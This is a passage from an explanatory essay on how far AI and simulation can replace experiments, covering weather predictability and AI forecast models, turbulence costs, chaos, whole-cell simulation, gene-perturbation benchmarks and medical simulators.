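The meteorologists Žagar and Szunyogh questioned Zhang and colleagues' methods, including how they had handled model error. Sun and colleagues answered in *Reply to "Comments on 'What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?'"* (2020) that model error doesn't affect the intrinsic limit, which would remain even with a perfect model. That is true, but the estimate of the limit comes from comparing runs of imperfect models with each other, so its accuracy depends on how well those models simulate error growth. Other simulations of this kind have given somewhat longer limits, with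 errors levelling off after 17 days in the mid-latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

If these estimates are roughly right, a superintelligent system could extend daily weather forecasts by about five days, but only with a much more accurate estimate of the atmosphere's current state. This fits Amodei's expectation that AI would predict chaotic systems only marginally further ahead. Better use of existing observations could improve that estimate, but nobody knows whether it could cut the error to a tenth without new observations.

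### Forecasts from AI models

Within the two-week limit, AI has improved forecasts and greatly reduced the computing they need. A typical AI weather model is trained on about 40 years of past weather. It predicts the state of the atmosphere 6 to 24 hours ahead, then repeats the process on its own output to forecast further ahead. Such models now outperform the best physics-based forecasts on many standard measures, and leading forecasting centres have begun to use them.

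AI weather models can run up to 10,000 to 100,000 times as fast as modern physics-based models, according to Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade in Probabilistic Machine Learning Weather Prediction Models*. The gain depends on the comparison. In Selz and Craig (2023), *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, an experiment with Huawei's AI model Pangu-Weather took 16 core hours (a core hour is one processor core running for an hour). ICON, a physics-based model, took 2,900 core hours on a similar grid, about 180 times as many, and 1,300,000 on a grid fine enough to represent storms directly. These runs all used ordinary processors, but AI models usually run on graphics processors, which suit them better. None of these figures includes training or the work of combining observations into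 a starting state, for which AI models generally still rely on physics-based systems.

Neural networks can forecast weather from past data alone, which researchers once thought was hopeless. They can learn a general rule for how weather changes and apply what they learn from a storm in one region to similar storms elsewhere. One earlier estimate was that forecasting from past data would require $10^{30}$ years of weather records. It was far too high because it assumed that a forecaster would search the records for a day whose weather closely matched today's and see what happened next. A calculation of the effort required for protein folding was also far too pessimistic because it assumed the wrong method.

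### Error growth in AI models

An AI model that forecasts the weather well may still be wrong about how predictable the atmosphere is. When Selz and Craig started Pangu-Weather from states that differed by a thousandth of today's uncertainty, the forecasts moved apart slowly, at about the same rate as forecasts with large starting differences. After three days, the variation in wind energy between them was about 100,000 times smaller than in ICON, a physics-based model. If small errors grew as slowly in the atmosphere as they do in Pangu-Weather, better measurements could extend forecasts indefinitely.

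In their later study, Selz and Craig tested six AI models of different sizes and designs, and none reproduced the butterfly effect in a physically consistent way. Some showed no rapid early growth of small errors. Others did, but the growth came from rounding errors and had no connection with storms. In two models, this growth disappeared when the researchers ran them on ordinary processors instead of graphics processors.

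Chen and colleagues tested four newer models that generate a range of possible forecasts. All four showed errors spreading to larger scales, but they concluded that such models are poor at reproducing rapid early error growth at small scales. The evidence is clearest for NeuralGCM, which combines physics with a neural network. At a scale of about 400 kilometres, its forecasts began with less than a tenth of the expected variation and didn't reach the expected level later. Forecasts from the other three models began near the maximum variation at that scale, so they could show little growth. The test was also limited to forecasts starting from a single day in June 2021.

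A likely explanation is that the training data leave out the small, fast motions in which errors grow most quickly. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, tested this on a simple artificial system with 8 slow variables, representing large weather patterns, and 256 fast ones. Networks trained on the complete data reproduced the rapid growth of errors, but predicted the slow variables about seven times less accurately than networks trained on only the slow variables, sampled at longer intervals.

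They found a similar trade-off in Pangu-Weather, which comes in versions with different time steps. The version with 24-hour steps gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days. The version with one-hour steps showed error growth more like the butterfly effect, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. It applies its network 24 times as often, so accumulated errors may explain part of the drop.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues argue that the networks learn the average effect of small motions on large ones without representing the small motions themselves. This coarse-graining improves the forecasts. A physics-based model needs an explicit formula for the same effect, and that formula is often a major source of error. So AI has reduced both model error and computing time in weather forecasting. It could reduce the error because the training data came largely from observations, not just from another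 simulation.

### A claim of skill beyond 30 days

Vonich and Hakim argue that the two-week limit may be wrong. They took GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind, and looked for starting states that would have led to better forecasts. Because GraphCast is a neural network, a computer can calculate how its forecast error $\mathcal{L}$ would change if any number in the starting state $x$ changed slightly. They repeatedly adjusted the whole state in the direction that reduced the error:

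$$x_{i+1} = x_i - \eta\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_i}$$

where $\eta$ controls the size of each adjustment.

For 732 starting times in 2020, researchers adjusted the forecast's starting state to match the weather that followed. This reduced the error at ten days by 86% on average and by at least 77% in every forecast. For 61 of the starting times, they also adjusted the state to match 32 days of weather. These forecasts were about as accurate at 15 days as ordinary ones were at five, and they met a common standard of usefulness until day 27.5. The adjustments were about as large as the errors analysts normally expect in a starting state.

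Vonich and Hakim accept that nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, since finding each starting state required knowing the weather that followed. They claim that accurate long forecasts exist for the real atmosphere, which would be surprising if errors in small swirls inevitably ruined every forecast after two weeks. They suggest that small-scale errors may have only a weak effect on large weather patterns.

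The adjustments may instead have compensated for GraphCast's mistakes. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted starting states to Pangu-Weather, the largest reduction in its error was 21%, at day four, compared with 62% for GraphCast. Part of the gap arises because Pangu-Weather can use only some of the adjusted information. But more accurate starting states should have helped both models substantially.

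Another objection is that the method resembles an adversarial attack, in which someone makes tiny changes to an image so that a neural network misidentifies it. Vonich and Hakim reply that attackers try to increase a network's error, while they reduced it, and that having to match 56 successive weather maps constrains the adjustments much more than having to change one label. On average, their adjustments also strengthened the circulation of air between the tropics and subtropics, and balloon measurements suggest that the standard weather record underestimates this circulation. However, adding the average adjustment to every starting state reduced the error by only 1–2%, so nearly all of the improvement came from changes specific to each forecast.

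Vonich and Hakim now express doubt about their earlier interpretation of the 30-day result. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), they left the starting state alone and adjusted GraphCast's internal settings separately for each forecast. This reduced the error over ten days by 76%, compared with 79% from adjusting the starting state and 80% from adjusting both. A good match with the weather therefore can't show whether the starting state or the model was wrong, which was also the problem with the tennis ball. Adjusting the model separately for each day reduced the error by 87%, but they say this flexibility makes it more plausible that they were only fitting the particular weather that occurred.

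A partial remedy was to accept a change to the starting state only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. The improvement from changing the starting state alone then fell from 79% to 31% for GraphCast and rose from 14% to 21% for Pangu-Weather. These states may be better estimates of the real atmosphere, but both models learned from the same weather record and could share its errors. If independent observations confirm the states, more computation could extract better information about past weather from existing measurements. The two-week limit remains the better-supported estimate for daily weather, though the evidence for it also comes from simulations.

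### The computing cost of turbulence

Turbulent flow is also difficult to simulate for a reason that has nothing to do with measuring its starting state. Large swirls break up into smaller ones until viscosity, the internal friction of the fluid, smooths out the smallest. The Reynolds number compares the fluid's tendency to keep moving with this friction:

$$Re = \frac{UL}{\nu}$$

Here $U$ is the speed of the flow, $L$ is the size of the object and $\nu$ is the fluid's viscosity divided by its density. For a tennis ball moving through air at 20 m/s, $Re$ is about 90,000.

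The smallest swirls are smaller than the largest by a factor of roughly $Re^{3/4}$. A simulation that represents all of them needs about that many grid points in each of three directions, or $Re^{9/4}$ in total. It also has to take shorter time steps to follow the smaller swirls, so the number of steps grows as $Re^{3/4}$. The total work is therefore proportional to

$$Re^{9/4} \times Re^{3/4} = Re^3$$

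Simulating a flow with a Reynolds number ten times higher takes about 180 times as many grid points and 1,000 times as much computation. By this estimate, the tennis ball needs over 100 billion grid points. An airliner's wing has a Reynolds number of roughly 30 million, so simulating the flow around it would take nearly 40 million times as much computation as the ball. Even a computer ten million times more powerful could only simulate flows with Reynolds numbers about 215 times higher.

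A proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, would not by itself make them faster to solve. OpenAI claimed such a proof in 2026. The best-known mathematical question about the equations is whether a smooth flow can develop infinite speeds, and the answer wouldn't reduce the number of swirls that a simulation has to represent. A proof could help if its method suggested a faster algorithm.

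Engineers usually avoid the full calculation by simulating only the larger swirls, or only the average flow, and using a formula for the rest. A superintelligent system could probably find better formulas. It could test them against full simulations at lower Reynolds numbers, without a laboratory, but applying them at much higher Reynolds numbers would be extrapolation.

### Weak comparisons in machine learning for fluids

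Many researchers have tried to speed up fluid simulations with neural networks, but their reported gains are often unreliable. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning for fluid-related partial differential equations* (2024), Nick McGreivy and Ammar Hakim found 76 papers that claimed to outperform a standard numerical method. They judged that 60 of these (79%) had used a weak baseline, meaning an unfairly poor method for comparison.

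A fair comparison between a neural network and a conventional program matches them on accuracy or running time, and uses a numerical method that is efficient for the problem. Suppose a network takes one second and has an error of 1%, while a conventional program takes 1,000 seconds and has an error of 0.001%. The network is 1,000 times faster, but its error is 1,000 times larger. With a coarser grid, the conventional program might also reach an error of 1% in one second, and then the network would have no advantage. McGreivy and Hakim also found evidence that researchers were less likely to report negative results, so published results probably make the networks look better than they are.

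Weather researchers can compare AI models with a stronger standard, because forecasting centres have spent decades improving their physics-based models and publish their forecasts. Newer AI work on longer forecasts also makes this comparison. *Long-Range Distillation* (2025) describes a network that learned from more than 10,000 years of artificial weather generated by another AI model, and that matched the long-range system of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). This is evidence of progress in one branch of fluid simulation, but it doesn't show that claims about pipes, engines or wings have become more reliable. Even in weather, speed-ups can differ as widely as 180 times and 100,000 times, depending on the choice of model and hardware.

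### Chaos and irreducibility as limits on intelligence

Heninger and Johnson use chaos to argue that some abilities have limits that no amount of intelligence can overcome. People already play tic-tac-toe almost perfectly, so a superintelligent system could hardly do better. In their view, long-range prediction of a chaotic system also leaves little room for improvement, but for a different reason: it is too hard for any intelligence. Even with perfect equations, errors would enter because instruments have limited precision, outside forces disturb the system, and heat and quantum effects move its atoms unpredictably. If an error the width of an atom doubled every second, it would reach a centimetre in 27 seconds.

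The argument is sound for predicting a chaotic system's exact state far beyond its horizon. How much it matters depends on how quickly errors grow compared with how far ahead people need to predict. The planets' orbits are also chaotic, but small errors take millions of years to grow substantially, so astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead.

In *Can AI Solve Science?*, the physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram proposes a different limit, based on what he calls computational irreducibility. The only way to find out what an irreducible process will do is to work through every step. Wolfram argues that natural processes are often computations as sophisticated as any that a person or an AI could perform, so no predictor can always reach the outcome in fewer steps. He concludes that AI will never completely "solve science".

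He illustrates this with a cellular automaton, a row of cells that change colour according to a simple rule. He trained a neural network with about 800,000 adjustable numbers on 32 million examples and had it predict how patterns would continue. It was usually right about the simple parts but got the details of the complicated parts wrong. One fairly small network's failure to find a shortcut is weak evidence that none exists.

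Predicting a chaotic system further ahead requires more precise measurements of its starting state, because small errors grow quickly. Irreducibility is a separate problem, in which no shortcut exists and a computer has to work through every step. For example, repeatedly doubling a number between 0 and 1 and dropping any whole part is a chaotic process, because errors double at every step. It still has a shortcut, since the result after $n$ steps is the fractional part of $2^n$ times the starting number. But each step uses up one binary digit of the starting number, so someone who knows 50 digits can predict only about 50 steps. A cellular automaton may have no shortcut, but its starting state can be known exactly, so a computer can predict it perfectly by running the rule.

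Irreducibility is a weaker objection to replacing experiments than it first appears, because a simulation can work through every step and still be faster or cheaper than the experiment. Wolfram accepts that every irreducible system has "pockets" of reducibility, aspects that people can predict with limited effort, and that science usually concentrates on these. AlphaFold used such a pocket in protein folding. Nobody can tell in advance how many more a superintelligent system would find.

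### Working around chaos

People often want to know an average or a range, which can remain predictable long after the exact state has become unpredictable. The atoms in a molecular simulation move chaotically, so two runs that start almost identically soon have the atoms in different positions, but both can give the same binding energy. Likewise, an engineer needs to know the average drag on a wing but not the position of every swirl of air behind it.

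Forecasters use the same principle for the weeks beyond the two-week limit. In *S2S-JEPA*, Dong and Mengaldo (2026) trained a network to predict only the slowly changing parts of the atmosphere and ignore the unpredictable details. Its overall skill was comparable to ECMWF's physics-based forecasts, and it did better on several measures five to six weeks ahead. Such forecasts might show that a region will probably be warmer than usual, but they can't show whether it will rain on a particular afternoon.

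A simulator must stay realistic to produce even good statistics. Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran nine AI weather models for a simulated year in *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?* Some became unstable, drifted from realistic conditions or stopped reproducing the seasons. The stable ones damped small disturbances but still produced different weather from different starting states.

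Heninger and Johnson point out that the statistics of a chaotic system can be unpredictable too. Some systems settle into one of several kinds of behaviour depending on how they start, and in others the statistics change chaotically over time. A superintelligent system might find patterns in these systems that people have missed, but it could not recover the information that chaos has destroyed.

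Chaotic systems can also be controlled by repeatedly measuring and correcting them. In 1990 the physicists Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed that small, well-timed nudges can hold a chaotic system in a regular motion, and experimenters soon did this with a vibrating magnetic ribbon. If a controller measures the system at intervals of $s$ with an error of $\delta_0$, the error grows only to about $\delta_0 e^{\lambda s}$ before the next measurement. The controller needs to predict only as far as that measurement, however long the system runs. A more intelligent controller could choose better nudges, but it would still need sensors.

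Engineers can also choose designs in which errors shrink. A computer chip, for example, restores every signal to a clear 0 or 1, so small electrical disturbances don't build up. Engineers also add dampers to structures that might otherwise shake unpredictably. A superintelligent system designing a machine from scratch could favour parts it knew how to simulate, and so avoid many tests.

Single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically in some conditions, according to Heninger and Johnson, who consider it unsettled whether this chaos affects the brain as a whole. If the chaos averages out within each neuron, a simulation could represent each neuron with a few simple equations. Otherwise, it might have to represent individual proteins, and possibly their quantum behaviour, and it still could not predict exactly what a particular brain would do.

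## Simulating cells, organs and patients

A whole-cell simulation has to leave out nearly all of the atoms, and biologists have tried two ways of doing this. A mechanistic model lists the cell's molecules and reactions and computes what they do together. A learned model is a neural network trained on measurements of how cells respond to perturbations (deliberate changes such as switching off a gene or adding a drug). The most detailed mechanistic model so far covers one very simple bacterium. Learned models already make predictions for human cells, but much simpler methods are often as accurate.

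### A bacterium simulated from birth to division

In *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D* (*Cell*, 2026), Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues simulated how the bacterium JCVI-syn3A grows, copies its DNA and divides over a complete life cycle. This is the same bacterium that Stevens and colleagues modelled with 561 million beads. The J. Craig Venter Institute in California made it by removing almost every gene that a natural microbe could live without. It has 493 genes, while a human cell has about 20,000 that code for proteins.

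The simulation combines several methods because no single one could handle everything. It represents DNA as a string of beads moved by random collisions. Proteins and RNA molecules are particles that move randomly through a grid of cubes 10 nanometres wide and may react when they meet. Small molecules such as sugars are so numerous that ordinary equations for their average amounts are good enough. The programs regularly exchange results so that, for example, DNA replication slows when the metabolism runs short of DNA's building blocks.

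Reactions between particles happen by chance. If a space of volume $V$ contains $n_A$ molecules of one kind and $n_B$ of another, the probability that a pair reacts in a short time $\Delta t$ is

$$P = k\,\frac{n_A\,n_B}{V}\,\Delta t$$

The rate constant $k$ is different for each reaction, and the formula doesn't supply it. Someone has to measure, calculate or guess it.

The real cell cycle takes 105 minutes. According to the Center for Quantitative Cell Biology's *QCB team simulates a living cell that grows and divides* (2026), each simulated cycle took four to six days on two graphics processors, and the 50 cycles took 15,000 processor-hours in total. The simulation runs 55 to 82 times slower than the bacterium, so growing the cell is a faster way to find out only how fast it divides. But the simulation shows everything at once. Zan Luthey-Schulten, who led the work, compares one run to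 hundreds of simultaneous experiments.

The experimental data entered the work in different ways:

| Role | Examples |
|---|---|
| Measured beforehand | The genes, the amounts of many proteins, images of the cell's shape |
| Imposed or adjusted to fit | Growth of the membrane, which imaging data constrain; a force that pushes the two copies of the DNA apart |
| Compared with experiment | Length of the cycle, lifetimes of RNA molecules, number of ribosomes (the machines that make proteins) |
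| Predicted | How unevenly the molecules divide between the two daughter cells |

*Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides* (Yates, 2026) reports that the average simulated cell cycle was within two minutes of the real one. An earlier model, which treated the cell as a well-stirred mixture, gave a cycle of 97 minutes, according to *Have you ever wanted to simulate a whole cell*, from the newsletter Plenty of Room. The two-minute agreement isn't a fully independent test of the simulation, because the team repeatedly refined it against experiments. For instance, they used new measurements of how far DNA copying had progressed both to guide the model and to check it. Matching so many quantities at once is still impressive, because an adjustment that corrects one can easily spoil another. A stricter test would be to predict how removing a gene or altering the food changes the cycle,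 and then measure the change.

The prediction about daughter cells shows how much real randomness a cell contains. The simulated molecules split between the two daughters almost as if by independent coin tosses. If a cell has $n$ copies of a molecule, each daughter gets $n/2$ on average, with a typical variation of $\sqrt{n}/2$. With 1,000 copies, each daughter gets 500, give or take 16. With 10 copies, each gets 5, give or take 1.6, so one daughter can easily end up with twice as many as the other. Even a perfect simulator could predict only the spread of outcomes for molecules this rare.

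### The computing cost of a human cell

Nobody has simulated a human cell in this much detail, but a rough estimate of the cost is possible. *Compartment‐guided assembly of large‐scale molecular models with Bentopy* describes a model 200 nanometres across as about half the size of a typical JCVI-syn3A cell. A sphere 400 nanometres across has a volume of about 0.034 cubic micrometres. Suppose that the human cell has a volume of 2,000 cubic micrometres and divides once every 24 hours, and that the computation grows in proportion to volume and to simulated time. One bacterial cycle took about 300 processor-hours, so one human cell cycle would take

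$$300 \times \frac{2{,}000}{0.034} \times \frac{24}{1.75} \approx 2.4\times10^{8}\ \text{processor-hours}$$

That is about 27,000 years on one graphics processor. About 120,000 processors would finish in 12 weeks if two handled each bacterium-sized piece of the cell, as two did for the real bacterium, and if passing data between pieces took no time.

This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more. Human cells vary enormously in size, and their internal compartments and many more kinds of molecule would add work, though much of a large cell might not need a grid as fine as 10 nanometres. But AI companies already run clusters of about the required size, and a superintelligent system could plausibly find an algorithm a thousand times faster, which would reduce the requirement to 120 processors. Computing power is therefore unlikely to prevent the simulation of a single human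 cell for long, although a body has tens of trillions of cells.

### Missing rates and genes with unknown functions

Even the simplest cell contains parts that nobody understands. *Essential metabolism for a minimal cell* assembled a nearly complete map of the chemistry of the minimal cell JCVI-syn3A. Earlier annotation or experiments supported 98% of the enzyme reactions in the map. The paper also identified 30 genes that the cell needs but whose function is unclear. The map's predictions of which genes are essential scored 0.59 for agreement with experiments, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

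Biologists don't know how the bacterium in the 2026 simulation separates the two copies of its DNA before it divides, since it lacks the systems that other bacteria use. ScienceBlog's *Scientists Simulate an Entire Living Cell Growing and Dividing in 4D* explains that the team used an artificial repulsive force to push the copies apart. The simulated DNA therefore separates on time whether or not the force resembles anything in the real cell. The model also leaves out the ability of several ribosomes to read one RNA molecule at once, so it makes too little of some large proteins. Biologists know what is missing in this case, so programmers can add it.

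Without a laboratory, a superintelligent system could predict the shape of the protein made by each gene of unknown function, compare it with known enzymes and look for related genes in other species. This would probably produce good guesses about what many of the genes do, but the guesses would still need testing, and knowing what a protein does isn't enough to tell how fast it works.

Plenty of Room describes missing data as probably the biggest problem, and reports that the team had to combine measurements from different bacteria. Optimists hope to calculate the missing rates from the motion of atoms. But an energy error of 1 kcal/mol causes a fivefold error in a rate. If a result depended on the product of ten such rates, and their errors were independent, it would typically be off by a factor of $5^{\sqrt{10}}$, or about 160. Real cells contain feedback that compensates for many disturbances,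 so the error would often be smaller. Measurements of the whole cell can also rule out some combinations of rates, though whether they could determine every rate is a question of identifiability.

### Learning from perturbed cells

Learned models don't need rate constants. In the experiments that supply most of their training data, biologists use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to turn a chosen gene up or down in each of many thousands of cells. They then count the RNA copies of every gene in each cell, which shows how active the genes are. A model trained on these counts is meant to predict how active every gene would be after a change that nobody has tested. Such predictions could spare biologists many experiments, because 20,000 genes can form 200 million pairs, and each pair might behave differently in each type of cell.

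Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested seven deep-learning models, some of which had first learned from millions of unperturbed cells. In one test, the models learned from cancer cells in which experimenters had turned up 100 single genes and 62 pairs, and had to predict the effects of 62 other pairs. The simple method for comparison just added the effects of the two genes:

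$$\hat{y}_{AB} = y_A + y_B - y_0$$

Here $y_A$ and $y_B$ are a gene's activity after perturbing A alone and B alone, and $y_0$ is its ordinary activity, all on a logarithmic scale. If perturbing A doubles a gene's activity and perturbing B triples it, the formula predicts that perturbing both will raise it sixfold. All seven models had substantially larger errors than this formula.

Adding the two single effects doesn't always predict the combined effect, because genes sometimes interact. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found 5,035 cases, of a possible 124,000, in which a gene's activity clearly differed from the sum. A good model of the cell should be most useful in these cases, but none of the seven models identified them more reliably than a rule that predicts no change in any gene. That rule flags an interaction wherever the two single effects have a large sum.

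Another test, which only some of the models could attempt, was to predict the effects of perturbing single genes that had not been perturbed in the training data. None of those models consistently beat a baseline that always predicted the average response to the training perturbations. A simple linear model that had learned from perturbations in a different type of cell did consistently win. Data from perturbed cells helped much more than data from a far larger number of unperturbed cells.

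Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used only four datasets, all from cancer cells, and most of the models they tested date from 2024 or earlier. But they asked the models' developers to review the study's code, so careless use of the models is unlikely to explain the results.

Averages do so well partly because different perturbations often have similar effects. In *Systema*, Viñas Torné, Wiatrak and colleagues (2025) found that in one dataset 46% of perturbed cells were in the resting stage before they copy their DNA, compared with 25% of unperturbed cells, because damage to many different genes had made cells stop dividing. A model that learns only this common reaction scores well on a standard test but doesn't show what any particular gene does. After they corrected for the common reaction, predicting the effects of new perturbations was much harder than the usual scores suggested, though some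 methods partly recovered the effects of groups of related genes.

### High correlations and wrong genes

Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VCBench*, a benchmark that first appeared in April 2026, show how much the choice of score matters. They tested nine models, three of them simple baselines, on people, cell types, genes and drugs that were absent from the training data. These are some of the results:

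| Test | Score | Result | Plain meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells from new people | Correlation between predicted and measured changes | Above 0.9 for all nine models | The broad pattern of rises and falls is right |
| Cells from new people | Overlap of the 50 most affected genes | About 0.35 | About 17 or 18 of the 50 genes are right |
| New drugs, two models | Direction | About 81% | For genes that clearly changed, "up" or "down" is right four times in five |
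| New drugs, the same two models | Predicted size divided by real size | Under 0.30 | The overall predicted effect is less than a third as large as the real one |

The test on new people was fairly easy because all the cells received the same immune signal, interferon, and the models had been trained on how other people's cells respond to it. An overlap of 0.35 is far better than chance, since two random lists of 50 from the 2,000 genes would share only one or two. But a biologist who used the prediction to choose 50 genes for further study would pick the wrong gene about two-thirds of the time.

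Getting the size wrong by this much is serious too. If a model shrank every change equally to 0.3 of its true size on a logarithmic scale, a gene whose activity really rose eightfold would appear to rise less than twofold. Uncertainty explains part of the shrinkage. Suppose a model knows that a gene will change by an amount $m$ but is only 81% sure of the direction. The prediction with the smallest expected squared error is

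$$0.81\,m - 0.19\,m = 0.62\,m$$

A model can therefore have good statistical reasons to shrink its predictions, although 0.62 is still twice the ratio in the benchmark. A simple linear baseline got the overall size nearly right but the direction right only 49% of the time, no better than chance.

Performance fell further in less familiar conditions. When Mao and colleagues tested the models on cancer cell types chosen to differ from the training data instead of at random, the overlap of the top 50 genes fell by 21%, but the correlation fell by only 3%. For pairs of genes, the overlap was below 0.20 for every model, even when the training data included both genes separately or in other pairs.

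More data didn't always help. Adding one older dataset improved all six scores on average for a separate study of the same cell type, while adding another made all six worse. Improving one score can also lower another. Retraining a model with a different measure of error raised its accuracy on direction from 79% to 88% but reduced its overlap in the top 50 genes from 14% to 4%.

### The Virtual Cell Challenge

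CASP gave protein researchers an accepted blind test, and the Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation in California, has tried to create one for cells. For its first Virtual Cell Challenge, in 2025, it reduced the activity of 300 genes in human embryonic stem cells and measured about 300,000 cells. More than 1,200 teams received some of the results and submitted predictions for the rest.

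The Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* concludes that the models still didn't consistently outperform naive baselines on all the measures, though it reports significant improvements on two of the three scores:

- The discrimination score tested whether each prediction was closer to the real result for its own gene than to the results for other genes.
- The differential expression score tested whether the model had identified the right set of changed genes.
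- The mean absolute error was the average difference between predicted and measured activity over all genes.

Almost every model did worse than the baseline on mean absolute error. The rules gave no extra penalty for this, so the leading teams mostly ignored that measure and concentrated on the other two scores. Competitors also found that the discrimination score rose when they made all their predicted changes larger, and the third-placed team scaled its predictions to take advantage of this. Such predictions would not help a biologist who wanted to know the size of an effect.

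The winning team in the Arc Virtual Cell Challenge, from the company BioMap, combined a neural network with simple statistics, such as how often each gene had changed in the training data. The team had found that purely AI-based approaches didn't reliably beat statistical baselines. Turbine's *How did we get a regression model to the top* (2025) describes an entry that was based on a method from 1970, led the competition for a while and finished 15th. In *14th place in the Arc Virtual Cell Challenge*, pablormier, whose team used a small model that trained in minutes, complained that the field lacked robust and biologically meaningful scores. Arc had already added a separate prize based on seven scores. Altos Labs won it with a neural network trained on data from about seven million cells.

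The second challenge, described in the Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026), was harder and closer to what biologists need. Competitors had to predict how turning down genes would affect six types of cell, three for practice and three for the final ranking. They saw measurements of the cells in their ordinary state but none of their responses to perturbations. They could train on any other data, including their own. Many cells of medical interest are rare or don't survive well outside the body, so a model that could predict their responses from data on cells that are easier to study would remove the need for some experiments that can't be done. The final ranking combined six scores to make it harder to win by exploiting one.

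Arc announced the winners in November, according to Greenwood's *Scientists Are Pursuing the Dream of a 'Virtual Cell'* (2026). Illumina, which makes DNA sequencing machines, came first among about 1,500 competitors. *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet DeepTech深科技, gives the winning score as 0.4399 and reports that the top seven teams all used real experiments to find their answers. The score combines six measures, so it can't be read as a percentage of correct predictions.

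Illumina credits its victory to a new algorithm and its Billion Cell Atlas, a collection of perturbation experiments on more than 200 types of cell that it is building with drug companies. By the company's own assessment, the predictions are highly accurate. The victory alone doesn't show how much of the performance came from the algorithm and how much from data that most competitors didn't have. Illumina has released an open-source version of the algorithm, so other researchers can find out by training it on public data. If the atlas was mainly responsible, a very large set of experiments on some cells made it possible to skip experiments on others. That would be a real benefit, but a superintelligent system would then have a reason to want more experiments first.

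### Better scores and more data

Defenders of learned models argue that poorly chosen measures have hidden real progress. Most genes hardly change after a typical perturbation, so a method that predicts the average response has a small error even though it uses no information about the perturbed gene. Henry Miller and colleagues argued in *Nature Biotechnology* in 2026 that deep-learning models can outperform baselines on calibrated measures. On a well-calibrated measure, a repeat of the real experiment should score much better than the average response. If the two score about the same, the measure can't identify a good model.

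This is a fair criticism of some of the tests, and Mao and colleagues accept that scores focused on the specific effects of each perturbation can reveal advantages of deep learning. But it doesn't explain every poor result, because the overlap of the 50 most affected genes is specific to the perturbation, and it was low.

The large perturbation model, which researchers at the drug company GSK published in 2025, supports the argument for more data. It treats the perturbation, the type of cell and the quantity measured as three separate inputs, so it can combine data from laboratories that perturbed different genes and measured different things. In its developers' tests, it predicted unseen results better than several earlier models, and its accuracy improved as they added data. But it needs some data from a type of cell before it can predict anything about that type, so researchers could not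 have entered it in the 2026 challenge without changing it.

Companies have made broader claims. In August 2026, Eric Xing of GenBio AI told Axios for *The race to build a virtual cell* that the company would soon release "the world's first implementation of the virtual cell". He and his co-authors had proposed in *Nature Medicine* to connect models of DNA, proteins, cells, tissues and health into one simulator. Outsiders can't test the system until it is released, whereas Arc had scored Illumina's result against hidden measurements. Axios describes the aim as filtering out weak drug candidates early, and animal studies and clinical trials would still follow.

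Connecting models also compounds their errors. If five linked models were each right 80% of the time, and the final answer were right only when all five were, it would be right about a third of the time. This assumes the errors are independent, and measurements at the intermediate stages could correct some of them.

### Simulated patients with diabetes

Regulators already accept simulation for a few questions about the whole body, even though nobody can simulate its cells. In 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) agreed that a simulator from the universities of Virginia and Padova could replace animal trials of insulin control systems for type 1 diabetes. In these systems, a sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, software calculates how much insulin the person needs, and a pump delivers it. A software error can be fatal, because too much insulin causes dangerously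 low blood glucose.

A simpler model from 1979 shows how such a simulator works. The concentration of glucose in the blood, $G$, changes at the rate

$$\frac{dG}{dt} = -(p_1 + X)\,G + p_1 G_b + \frac{R_a}{V}$$

Here $G_b$ is the person's usual glucose level, $X$ is the current effect of insulin, $R_a$ is the rate at which a meal adds glucose, and $V$ is the volume of fluid through which the glucose spreads. The parameter $p_1$ sets how quickly glucose would return to its usual level without extra insulin. A second equation makes $X$ rise and fall some time after the insulin does, and this delay makes glucose hard to control.

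The Virginia and Padova simulator uses about a dozen equations of this general kind. Its developers estimated many of the parameters from experiments on about 200 people without diabetes, who ate meals containing chemically labelled glucose. The labels let the researchers distinguish glucose from the food from glucose made by the liver. They then adapted the model to type 1 diabetes and created 300 virtual patients: 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. Each has different parameters, so the group varies about as much as real patients do. Engineers can give all 300 the same breakfast and see whether the software lets anyone's glucose fall too low.

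Even with the virtual patients, trials in people were still needed. The first version was weaker at representing low glucose, so a later one added glucagon, a hormone the body uses to counter it. Exercise, illness and forgotten meals are still hard to represent because they depend on what patients do as well as how their bodies work.

### Simulated heart cells

Some drugs cause a dangerous heart rhythm by interfering with the flow of charged atoms through the membranes of heart cells. The voltage across the membrane, $V_m$, follows

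$$C\,\frac{dV_m}{dt} = -\sum_i I_i$$

where $C$ is the membrane's capacity to store charge and each $I_i$ is the current through one kind of channel or pump. A drug that blocks a channel reduces its current to

$$I_i^{\text{drug}} = \frac{I_i}{1+(c/\text{IC}_{50})^h}$$

Here $c$ is the drug's concentration, $\text{IC}_{50}$ is the concentration that halves the current, and $h$ describes how steeply the effect increases with concentration. The simulation runs a series of heartbeats with the reduced currents to test whether the cell recovers properly between beats.

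For years, drug developers judged the risk of a dangerous heart rhythm mainly by whether a drug blocked one potassium channel, hERG, because blocking it delays the heart's electrical recovery after each beat. But verapamil, a common heart drug, blocks hERG and rarely causes this rhythm, since it also blocks an opposing calcium current. Developers who tested only hERG would wrongly reject verapamil, while a simulation that combines the currents can show that the effects of blocking them largely cancel out.

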